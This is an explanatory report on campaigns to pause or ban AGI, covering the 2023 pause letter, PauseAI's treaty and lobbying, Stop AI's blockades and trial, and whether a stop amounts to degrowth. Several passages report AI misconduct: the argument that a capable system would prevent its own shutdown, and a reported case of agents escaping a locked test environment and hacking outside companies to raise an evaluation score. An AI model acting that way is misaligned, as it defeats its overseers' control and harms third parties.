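# Campaigns to Stop or Pause AGI: Aims, Tactics and the Question of Degrowth

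## What a pause, a stop and degrowth mean

Since 2023 activist groups, most visibly in San Francisco and London, have campaigned to halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do almost any intellectual task a person can do. Some want a pause and others a permanent ban. They lobby legislators, promote treaties, march, go on hunger strike and block the doors of AI companies. The campaigns raise practical questions about what each group demands, how it expects to get it, and what has resulted from its efforts. Critics charge that stopping AGI would amount to degrowth, a deliberate shrinking of the economy, and some degrowth economists have begun to argue for restraining AI for their own reasons. Whether a stop would be degrowth depends on what would halt and what degrowth means, and people often use both "stop" and "degrowth" loosely.

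### The systems in question

Definitions of AGI vary. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as AGI if it can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform people across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The protest group Stop AI sets a higher bar and requires a system to be more intelligent and productive than any one person in every domain. This is close to what most writers call superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people in nearly all cognitive tasks. A law that banned only superintelligence could leave AGI legal. People also disagree about whether AGI exists yet. OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia,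 spoke openly of its arrival around the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. GPT-4 was one in March 2023, as was GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Companies train these models before releasing them to the public. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips in data centres adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on large amounts of data. Researchers use the total computation in a training run as a rough proxy for how powerful the model will be. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP.

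Some researchers think that systems beyond this level could escape human control. Developers do not write a model's goals directly. They train it, which instils behaviour that they can test but cannot fully explain, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a superintelligent system's aims match human intentions (the "alignment problem"). A weak system with slightly wrong aims does limited damage, because people can correct it or switch it off. A much more capable one might foresee this and prevent it, since being switched off would defeat almost any aim it had. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) retells the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AGI told to make as many paperclips as possible does so even if that means eliminating people. The argument does not assume that the machine is malicious or conscious. In *When AI builds itself*, published in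 June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark consider AI that designs its own successors. The rare misalignment in today's models might then compound from one generation to the next until people lose control, though they think it also possible that such models would solve the problem.

In a 2023 survey of computer scientists that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% or more, while about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% within a decade. No one has a way to check these judgements. There is firmer evidence for one step in the argument, that AI agents can get round their confinement to pursue a goal people have set them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum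 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its own training, so people had not permanently lost control.

### The letter of March 2023

The demand for a pause reached a wide public through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public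 and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and policymakers would set up regulators, liability rules and a system for tracking large pools of computing power.

By August 2026, 31,810 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Pranksters added a few false names early on, before the institute properly checked signatures.

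No laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, observed that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute (2024) acknowledged that the pause had not happened but pointed to progress on regulation. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff had guessed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. As a precedent they cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The parallel is weakened by the fact that most of those biologists depended on public funders who could enforce the rules, whereas the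 AI laboratories of 2023 were commercial rivals with no common funder.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others thought it drew attention to science fiction instead of the harm AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because a six-month pause, though better than nothing, was far too short. He argued that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. His complaint anticipated a lasting division in the campaigns between people who want time to make AGI safe and people who want it never built.

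### Four demands

In this report, a pause is a halt to training more capable general AI until stated conditions are met. A stop is an open-ended ban on developing AGI or superintelligence. Campaigners make four different demands, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from people responding to one as if it were another.

The 2023 letter, the model of a fixed-term pause, would have halted only training runs beyond GPT-4, which at the time concerned a handful of companies. All other AI research could have continued, as could the sale and use of existing systems. Chips and data centres would have kept running, under closer watch. The institute admitted that six months was too short to put the safeguards it wanted in place, and defended the pause as a way to build political will. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate on the subject, notes that the debate's organisers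 could not find a participant to argue for the simple six-month version, partly because most people expected the companies to have more than six months of preliminary work to do anyway.

A pause until safety is shown has no fixed end date. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that works by lawful protest and lobbying, proposes a treaty under which states would allow the training of general systems beyond GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee their safety. The limit would apply to models above 10^12 parameters, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and any model likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Developers would also need permission to release models, from an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Governments would track chips and inspect data centres rather than close them. PauseAI would consider restricting better chips and the publication of training methods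 later, because cheaper training would eventually make the limit impossible to enforce. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would still be allowed. The plan shifts the burden of proof, since training would resume only when someone demonstrated safety, whereas under the 2023 letter it could resume unless someone extended the pause. PauseAI accepts that the pause would be permanent if the alignment problem proves unsolvable. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence also calls for a prohibition with conditions for lifting it.

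A conditional pause takes effect only when its conditions are met, not when a company agrees to it. The protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) asks the head of every major laboratory to promise to stop developing frontier models if every other laboratory in the world credibly does the same, with independent auditors to check. Existing models would stay in use. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining a July march in San Francisco on the understanding that nobody was calling for a ban on language models. Sloan thought that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the ones already available.

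The promise addresses the competitive pressure that made the 2023 letter fail, since no company risks being the only one to stop. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. But companies would still be tempted to cheat. Favaro and Clark point out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. They add that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Stop the AI Race's wording covers the trigger and the auditing but does not say when training could resume.

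Two similar proposals are easily confused with this one. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a "conditional" treaty that depends on danger rather than on rivals, with states pausing AI once government safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. The petition "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the end of July 2026, does not call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories want governments and companies to develop ways to slow down in case they need to.

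A permanent ban goes furthest. Stop AI wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models, disband the companies devoted to it, and destroy every existing model that matches or exceeds GPT-4. That would have meant a few systems in 2023, but by 2026 it would cover every frontier model on the market. States would also track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and deny it to anyone who tried to restart the work.

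Asked whether it wants to ban all AI, Stop AI answers "not necessarily" and says it would leave room for tools built for a single domain. It would first cap training at 10^25 FLOP, then lower the cap to 10^12, a ten-trillionth of that, to keep ahead of more efficient algorithms. A modern graphics chip performs 10^12 operations in less than a second, so the lower cap, read literally, would rule out nearly every neural network in use, including medical ones. Stop AI likens the figure to the power of IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing computer of 2011, but Watson's rating was in operations per second, while the cap is on total operations. The group foresees disruption and would phase out the larger systems gradually if it could, but holds that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

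Other plans for a ban are narrower. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban AGI and superintelligence and cap the computation used for training, with states lowering the caps as methods improved. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes that an international body ban large-scale training and restrict some research, partly to allow time to learn how to build AI safely. In that respect the proposal resembles a long pause, despite its title.

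### Growth, degrowth and accelerationism

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year, and economic growth is the increase in GDP after inflation. Post-growth is an umbrella term for economic views that reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. According to O'Neill and colleagues, its adherents argue that economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

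Degrowth belongs to this family, but its advocates go beyond indifference to GDP. They want a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, for ecological and social ends. They aim to cut throughput, the energy and materials that pass through an economy and come out as goods, waste and emissions. GDP would probably fall as a result, but that is not the goal. Under most degrowth plans, some sectors, such as health care and public transport, would expand while others shrink.

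Output falls in both degrowth and a recession, but a recession is unplanned. It happens in an economy that relies on growth to keep people in work, it harms whichever firms lose their customers first, and governments try to end it as fast as they can.

Accelerationism is the opposite view, that people should develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible. Its best-known recent form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which has a following in Silicon Valley. O'Neill and colleagues, who oppose it, say its adherents believe that everything good comes from growth and that free markets should steer technology. Someone who believes this would see a pause on AI and a smaller economy as the same mistake, which helps explain why pause campaigns are accused of seeking degrowth.

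But a government could halt frontier training or cut throughput without doing the other. If training stopped while existing models stayed in use, the most direct loss would be the output that AGI would have added, and the economy might still grow. Axios estimated in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so a sudden halt could also cause an ordinary recession, though this would be an unintended effect of the policy. Stop AI's lower cap is harder to distinguish from degrowth because it would deliberately take working systems out of the present economy, though to prevent extinction and not to save energy or materials.

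## PauseAI: lawful protest and lobbying for a treaty

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had first made him worry about AI. He put his job as head of a software firm on hold because he thought alignment research was falling behind AI's growing capabilities. Five people held the group's first protest that May, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In November members protested at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, where governments signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause a catastrophe. By May 2024, shortly before the next summit in Seoul, there were protests in thirteen countries.

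Meindertsma called the Bletchley declaration a small first step towards the binding treaties he wanted. He cited two precedents, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. Both were probably easier to agree on than a halt to frontier AI would be, since manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals and no army depended on the lasers.

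### Structure and money

PauseAI is now a federation. PauseAI Global gives new national groups their first funding and coordinates work across countries. Its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. The groups in Britain, France and Germany are separate legal entities and raise their own money. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is fully independent and works with the others only informally.

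Joseph Miller directs PauseAI UK. He recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that he and Alistair Stewart were the only people at its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By spring 2026 the group had a deputy director, Matilda da Rui, and was spending about £100,000 a year on all its staff and activities. PauseAI Global had paid for everything so far but could continue only until the end of June, and Miller was appealing for donations. About 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event when asked.

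### The proposed treaty

PauseAI has revised its central proposal over the years, especially how to reach a treaty. In October 2024 it wanted world leaders to agree on a treaty at a summit and every UN member to sign it. By February 2025 three summits had produced nothing binding, and PauseAI had concluded that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too vulnerable to vetoes. It called for a new process that would be fast, win support from all countries, involve both the United States and China, and not be subject to a veto by any single country. These requirements are hard to reconcile, because if the treaty cannot work without the United States and China, either can block it by staying away, whatever the voting rules.

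PauseAI's proposed agency would have more power than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which it is based on. The IAEA leaves reactor licensing to national governments, whereas the AI agency would approve both the training and the release of models.

Training would be subject to two thresholds. Developers would need the agency's approval to train a model above the lower one, which PauseAI suggests setting at a billion parameters. That is small by current standards, and even OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. If governments adopted this figure, the agency would handle applications from university laboratories as well as the largest companies. The guarantee of safety would apply only above the higher threshold, roughly GPT-4's level.

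PauseAI originally defined part of that threshold by comparison with GPT-4's abilities, and later substituted an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the level barely moved, but inspectors would have a number to check. The measure is crude because exam scores are a poor guide to whether a model can hack a company or evade its operators, and models well behind the frontier now exceed 86%. Separate limits on parameters and computation still apply, and a model that exceeds any one of the three limits falls under the rule.

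Before releasing a model, a developer would have to show that it had no dangerous capabilities. Independent testers would try to provoke harmful behaviour ("red-teaming"), checking for a list of dangers that the agency could extend as AI improved. PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. The warning is reasonable, because a model may have a dangerous ability that testers fail to find. This is one reason to control training as well as release.

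Enforcement would rely mainly on tracking hardware, because very few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Inspectors could record the chips leaving the few factories that make them and track them to data centres. They could then look for forbidden training runs by monitoring the data centres' electricity use or requiring chips that report their location and activity. PauseAI would add financial intelligence and incentives for whistleblowers, which might expose runs that the hardware checks missed.

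PauseAI UK generally leaves the wording of a treaty to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement describes an executive council that acts by unanimous consent and at first includes only the United States and China. A technical body under the council would track chips, evaluate models and keep the definitions current. In an emergency, its director-general could change key thresholds for up to thirty days before needing the council's approval. This power would help with speed, but the unanimity rule would give the United States and China the individual vetoes that PauseAI wants to avoid.

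The agency would also decide when the pause could end. Besides the guarantee of safety, PauseAI requires strong democratic control of the technology, because a superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country to run. By April 2026 PauseAI had also proposed that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, and object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. Miller explains that countries afraid of missing out on the benefits could use the veto to bargain for a share, and that democracies could use it to stop an authoritarian government from using the system against its own people. Once researchers had solved alignment, the agency would control any superhuman AI before its deployment and could use that AI to enforce the agreement.

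None of this includes a measurable test of when safety counts as guaranteed. A government that joined could not estimate how long the pause would last. Even after the technical problem was solved, ending the pause would depend on a political agreement.

PauseAI urges individual countries to pause now rather than wait for the treaty, and singles out the United States and California because almost all the leading companies are there. But it does not expect any country to give up a competitive advantage for long unless others do the same, so a national pause could only be a stopgap. It also supports banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable when people commit crimes with their systems, both of which would slow development indirectly.

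### From worry to political pressure

In Miller's account of PauseAI's theory of change, people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and these thresholds form a bell curve. As AI improves, more people become worried without PauseAI having to persuade them. The group leaves most mass communication to other organisations and tries to give worried people something to do, such as joining a local group, writing to a member of parliament or coming to a march. An online platform called Catalyse suggests tasks to volunteers and helps them run their own projects. If the bell curve is right, the number of worried people should rise quickly at first, as the large middle group approaches its threshold, and more slowly later, as fewer people are left to convince.

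Miller sketches two ways this could lead to a pause. In the first, PauseAI UK becomes a lobby of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in every constituency who write to their MP and all turn up to the same meeting. (Britain has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 volunteers.) He put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20% with the group's existing staff and funding, and about 50% with ten staff, counting anyone who gives five hours a month as a dedicated volunteer. In the second scenario, an AI disaster that people survive makes the danger obvious to millions, PauseAI calls a march, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister has to open negotiations for a global pause.

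In both cases PauseAI needs to be acceptable to people who would not normally protest, and it requires its actions to be legal. The founders of Stop AI, who favoured blockades, broke with PauseAI over this requirement. PauseAI UK also commits to nonviolence, stays out of party politics and uses a more measured tone than most campaign groups. Many of its members had never taken part in activism. Miller considers this an advantage because it interests journalists and reassures the large part of the public that avoids politics.

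### Lobbying in London, Brussels and Washington

PauseAI UK's best-known lobbying campaign concerns Google DeepMind's safety promises. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to assess severe risks and to be open about the role of outside bodies in the assessment. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by 63 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking these commitments. TIME, which broke the story, found that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, the institute got early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have prompted this, but Google might have granted access anyway.

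Several of the signatories later spoke in a December 2025 parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. The group sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches, and Miller believes that three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used its notes. The debate was in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss a subject without voting on legislation, but it led to a working relationship with Mohamed, who tabled one of the group's amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and asked for its advice on questions to ministers. Among other changes, the group wanted a way to tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. When PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament about SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety, only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff attended.

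PauseAI also trains its organisers. About 60 volunteers from several countries attended its first conference, PauseCon, in London in June 2025. Afterwards, the German group organised a petition that 150 professors signed, and another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, offered to fund a second conference in Brussels, where five people had attended PauseAI's first protest. The organisers moved the conference from December to 21–23 February 2026, partly so that Stuart Russell could come, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. After two days of workshops, participants held a public conference inside the European Parliament.

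Brando Benifei, an Italian member who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, argued there that the Act's code of practice could also cover models that companies use only internally. Campaigners for a pause care about this because a dangerous system could cause harm before its release. Several participants have since met their own representatives in the parliament. Changing the code would still only regulate frontier models, not halt their training.

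PauseAI US lobbies in the United States, bringing volunteers to Washington for lobbying days with congressional offices. This work should matter most by PauseAI's own reasoning, since American law could bind most of the leading companies directly. Miller argues for working in Britain because it has influence beyond its size. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic have their second-largest offices there, and the British government started the series of AI summits.

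### How fast the protests are growing

Miller says that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months since the group began. He calls this estimate very rough and has told a sceptical supporter not to take the number literally. It can still be tested, because it implies that if N people come to one march, about N × 2^(t/7) will come to a march t months later.

PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a newer group more concerned with AI's present harms, jointly organised a march through London's King's Cross district on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus on AI, while Pull the Plug estimated 500. Miller regards his own count as highly uncertain. He thinks at least half the marchers belonged with PauseAI, but one participant guessed that three quarters had come with Pull the Plug. Attendance also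 depends on how hard the organisers work. Miller says a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy with other things.

From 300 people, a million is about 11.7 doublings away. At seven months each, that takes nearly seven years, until the end of 2032.

Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that about 1,000 people joined the next large march, in London on 21 November 2026, which PauseAI described as its largest rally so far. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, also reports that PauseAI organised the march and that it went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, but gives the turnout only as "hundreds".

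Miller's trend predicts about 710, which is consistent with either report. If attendance rose from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, it doubled about every five months. If 500 people marched in February, it took nearly nine months to double. Counting only PauseAI's own share of the February crowd, perhaps 150 people, shortens the doubling time to about three months. These counts support the claim that protests are growing but are too rough to establish the rate.

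The growth may also have been uneven. In September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, according to Foot. Miller told the newspaper that everything had changed in a week. This supports his view that events in AI bring people to PauseAI, but it also shows how few of them go on to march. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, even a crowd of 1,000 was equal to no more than a twentieth of the new sign-ups, though many of them may live far from London.

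If attendance keeps doubling every seven months, starting from 1,000 marchers in November instead of 300 in February brings the date of a million-person march forward only to the autumn of 2032. If it doubled every five months, the date would be early 2031. The supporter who questioned Miller used a forecast that AI would surpass the best human experts around February 2029. By then the trend would yield roughly 10,000 marchers, a hundredth of a million, and Miller relies on a disaster to make up the difference.

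### Objections from effective altruists

Some of the sharpest criticism of PauseAI comes from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and funds much of the research on AI safety. Many of them share PauseAI's fears but doubt that campaigning for a pause is the best response.

Critics argue that a pause adds less than specific rules would. Liability laws, compulsory testing and incident reporting could reduce risk soon, and a legislator can vote for them without believing that AI might kill everyone. PauseAI replies that it supports such rules too, and PauseAI UK is campaigning for an AI liability bill. Miller considers this the most useful law that Britain could realistically pass in the short term, and he sees smaller campaigns as a way to earn influence. He will not let them replace the main demand, because he thinks a weaker message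 would draw attention away from the worst dangers, and he likes that the group's name makes it awkward to retreat. The group's results so far support the critics' view of what can be won, since the amendment and the DeepMind letter both concerned narrow rules. But under such rules a company could still train a system that nobody could control, which is the outcome PauseAI exists to prevent.

Critics also consider a global pause too unlikely to be worth the effort. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* reports that many people find PauseAI's treaty politically unpalatable, because AGI might be a long way off and AI can do a great deal of good in the meantime. It quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared the debate about extinction to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The argument that AGI is far off is much weaker now that leaders of AI companies speak of it as having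 arrived, but a pause would still mean losing real benefits.

The supporter who had questioned Miller's growth figures also estimated the chance that a mass movement would succeed. He gave a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling, a 10% chance of a disaster that served as a warning, and a 10% chance that the government would then respond as hoped, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller objected that the last figure should be much higher because a government is far more likely to act after a disaster, and he put the chance of a disaster at 30%. With his disaster figure and, for illustration, a 50% chance that the government responds, the result rises to 7.5%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how politicians would behave after a disaster. Even if the British government responded as hoped, campaigners would still have to persuade the US and Chinese governments, and PauseAI UK can take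 credit only for what its work adds to protests that might happen without it.

The third worry is credibility. A group that asks for a worldwide halt may make lawmakers warier of everyone who talks about AI risk, including researchers with modest proposals, and the people who march with it may have other grievances. One participant in the February march complained that it felt like general left-wing hostility to big technology companies, and PauseAI UK's members argued at length over a chant telling "techbros" to go back to the basement. PauseAI answers that its tone is moderate and that it is not against technology. Miller told Foot that the group asks for less than climate campaigners do, because people could go on using energy and companies would only have to refrain from building the next generation of AI. The 63 politicians who signed the DeepMind letter evidently did not think that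 working with PauseAI would embarrass them, but the letter demanded that a company keep its promises, which is much easier for a politician to endorse than a pause.

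## Stop AI: blockades, a criminal trial and a break over violence

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter left PauseAI because it forbade lawbreaking. In 2024 they founded Stop AI to use civil disobedience, which means breaking the law deliberately, openly and nonviolently as a protest. Kirchner was a former electrical technician and neuroscience student from Seattle. Reichstadter had long experience with such tactics. Morgan writes that in 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

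The two sides had cooperated at first. In February 2024 Kirchner, then organising as No AGI, joined PauseAI US in a lawful protest outside OpenAI. PauseAI US says its leaders then refused to let the two men carry out illegal actions, such as chaining themselves to the company's doors. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US: "I kicked them out."

Stop AI began as a handful of people, most of whom shared a house in West Oakland. Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join them. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, met the founders at a pro-Palestinian protest and started coming to meetings.

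### Why a permanent ban, and why blockades

The group demands a binding international ban on AGI and superintelligence, with no conditions for lifting it. Kirchner justified this by saying that nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever. In an October 2024 press release, Stop AI put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. One of the organisers explained the figure by arguing that AGI would affect the world in more ways than anyone could model or control, so failures would keep happening and eventually one would be fatal.

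The conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a fatal failure were 1% every year, the total risk would pass 99% after about 460 years. If it started at 1% and halved each year as people learned to prevent failures, the total would never reach 2%. The organiser believed that there are fundamental limits to control, which would rule out the second case, but most researchers who worry about extinction do not make that claim. The press release itself cited surveys of AI experts that gave figures of 14% and 30%. A reader warned the group that people would check the 99% figure against expert opinion and dismiss Stop AI as cranks.

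The press release also said that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. Members would block OpenAI's gate, accept arrest, and return as soon as the police released them, until a judge kept them in custody. At trial they would argue that they had broken the law to prevent something worse. They hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking the doors until the company gave in, and that the publicity would bring in more people. The organiser was more cautious, and thought that a few people could be a nuisance to OpenAI but that stopping AI would require many communities to restrict the data, labour and hardware that companies use.

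The cautious version is easier to believe. Companies train models in data centres, and engineers can manage a training run without going into the office. Even if OpenAI shut down completely, its rivals would keep working. The legal plan also had a gap, because a jury's acquittal sets no precedent and the police could have arrested the same people for blocking the same door the next day.

### The blockades at OpenAI

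Stop AI says its members blocked the road outside OpenAI's building on Third Street in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to another of the company's offices, on Florida Street, on 24 September and 21 October. Kirchner and Reichstadter expected to stand trial for the three blockades in January 2025, though they thought a postponement was likely.

They were still awaiting trial on 22 February 2025, when the group returned to Third Street. According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* (2025), Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the company's doors and invited others to join. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat and locked a steel chain through the door handles. The protesters then sat down in front of the doors.

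According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), OpenAI then called 911, and police told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can have kept few people, if any, from working.

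### The subpoena and the delays

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours. The three admitted blocking the doors. They wanted a trial so they could make the case against AGI to a jury and, through the press, to the public.

They also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. In early November 2025 a defence investigator walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where Altman was talking with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena, a court order to testify. The stunt made national news. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. At a hearing on 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. The court quashed the subpoena in December, though Kaufmyn's lawyers hoped to issue another.

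Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported that the same hearing ended with a new trial date of 5 December. The court then moved the trial to 29 January 2026, and that date passed as well. Reichstadter had parted from Stop AI in August 2025. Morgan reports that he left amid internal disputes, while Stop AI has since said that it removed him. After a hunger strike outside Anthropic, he returned to OpenAI on 4 December in apparent violation of a court order to stay away. Police took him to the county jail, where he was still held without bond the next day. Kirchner did not attend the November hearing, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest.

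### Kaufmyn's conviction and jail term

Kaufmyn stood trial alone in 2026, the first Stop AI member to do so in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes a press conference the group held on the steps of City Hall an hour before she was due in court. About 20 members stood there, most of them in red, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since the court had summoned her only the previous Thursday. She faced up to a year in jail, guessed she would get about 30 days, and said she would accept the consequences.

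On 9 June 2026, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Jenkins took the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to get what they want. Her office did not allege that anyone was hurt, although a chained exit can be dangerous in a fire.

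The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days. She entered the county jail on 14 August, aged 69, expecting to serve about a week. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) attributes the reduction to time she had already served, while Israeli site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) attributes it to California's rules for counting days in custody. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. This is true only if it means jailed after a conviction, because Reichstadter had been in the same jail eight months earlier.

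Reichstadter was still awaiting trial in February 2026. He spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, but the District Attorney announced a verdict only against her, and it is unclear whether his case has ended. Kirchner's case could not go ahead because nobody could find him.

The jail term publicised the cause more than the trial did. News sites in Britain and the Middle East covered it, and Kaufmyn spoke from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026). Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights group and noted that some supporters were calling Kaufmyn the Rosa Parks of AI risk. Khan also describes a sit-in by more than 30 student activists at a Washington building housing an OpenAI lobbying office, where police arrested 13.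 The students were protesting about jobs, water use and technology companies' political influence, so the sit-in is weak evidence that Stop AI's example had spread.

### The necessity defence

Since 2024, Stop AI had planned to rely on a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The textbook case is someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. A defendant has to show that the harm was imminent, that there was no adequate legal alternative, that the act was likely to avert the harm, and that it did not cause a greater one. In California the defendant carries the burden of proof. Jurors there decide whether the defendant believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and whether a reasonable person would have believed so too. They do not decide directly whether the act was likely to work. The judge can keep the defence from the jury if the evidence on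 any element is too weak.

Shortly before Kaufmyn's verdict, the appeal court whose district includes San Francisco decided a similar case. In *People v. Hsiung*, a founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere appealed against convictions for entering a chicken farm and a duck farm without permission. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (Simpson, 2026) explains that the court held on 30 April 2026 that necessity did not apply as a matter of law. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian and trained volunteers well in advance, which undermined their claim to be responding to an emergency. They had also not used a state law that lets private citizens file official complaints about animal cruelty.

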